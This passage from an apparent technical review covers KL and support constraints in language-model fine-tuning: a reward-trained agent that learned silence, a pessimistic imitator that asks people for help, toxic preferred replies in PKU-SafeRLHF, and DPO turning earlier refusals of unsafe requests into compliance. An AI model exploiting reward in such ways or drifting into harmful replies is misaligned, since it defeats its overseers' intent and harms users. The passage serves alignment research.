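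The results come from three runs with 20 nats and three with 10, after Cohen and colleagues discarded a fourth 10-nat run that had learned poorly. They acknowledge that the experiment does not confirm every step of the theory. Silence was simple, but its simplicity did not come from being the best way to earn reward in general. They also did not measure how often teachers are silent in Mixtral's training data. Web text includes scripts and blank forms in which nothing follows a speaker's name, so Mixtral may have learned the pattern from real examples. In that case, the problem would be that the reference model imitates much more than good teachers, not that it gives weight to behaviour absent from its data.

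### Asking for help instead of guessing

The proposed alternative is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every model of the person that remains plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. Suppose one plausible model gives actions X and Y probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the only other gives them 0 and 1. The imitator then never takes X, takes Y 70% of the time, and asks a person for help the remaining 30%.

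If the true model of the person is among the models kept, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A policy's KL divergence from the person is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so limiting the second also limits the first. In effect, this is a support constraint that allows an action only if every plausible density model supports it. An ordinary imitator averages the models, so it would give an action some probability even if only one of them did.

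This is stricter than the constraints that Wang and Ge want to relax, but the agent can ask for help when the constraint leaves it with no good action. Earlier work by Cohen and colleagues showed that these requests become rare over time. The method has no experimental results because nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator efficiently. An ensemble of language models could approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic, since every model in it might miss the same possibility.

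### Harmful replies inside the support

Even a perfect density model can't distinguish harmful text from harmless text. *Negating Negatives* (2024) found that in 47% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public preference dataset about harmful content, both replies were unsafe, so the labeller could only choose the less bad one. About 34% of the preferred replies were toxic. The paper also reports that DPO tends to reinforce harmful preferred replies, which makes the model more harmful.

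A support constraint would not remove these toxic replies, because they are common in the data. A density model fitted to the preferred replies would learn to produce toxic ones about a third of the time. Capping the density ratio does not help either, because it only limits a policy's expected harm to M times the reference model's. If a third of the reference model's replies are toxic, M = 3 allows a policy whose replies are all toxic.

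A tight constraint can also suppress a cautious reply. In the three-response example, suppose A is a harmful answer, B is a vague one and C is a refusal that explains the danger. At β = 1, the KL-optimal policy still gives the harmful answer 43% of the time. A support threshold of 0.05 rules out the refusal, while a threshold of 0.01 allows the policy to refuse every time. Here the looser constraint produces less harmful text, but it also means that an error in C's reward could do more damage.

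Rare text is not especially likely to be harmful. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) examined the completions to which language models assigned the lowest probability and found mostly code, boilerplate and formatting debris. One of the least probable was a harmless note that no details were known.

Training on cautious replies does not guarantee a cautious model either. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests. It gives examples of requests from the training data that a model refused twice before DPO training but complied with afterwards. The paper attributes these reversals to likelihood displacement, which can move probability from refusals to harmful replies. A density term fitted only to refusals might have prevented them, because compliant answers would have scored badly, but the same term fitted to PKU-SafeRLHF's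 preferred replies would pull the policy towards toxic text.

Developers who want less harmful text therefore need a measure of harm, such as labels or a classifier, as well as an estimate of density. The method in *Negating Negatives* learns only from replies that people rejected, because rejections identify bad replies more reliably than preferences identify good ones.
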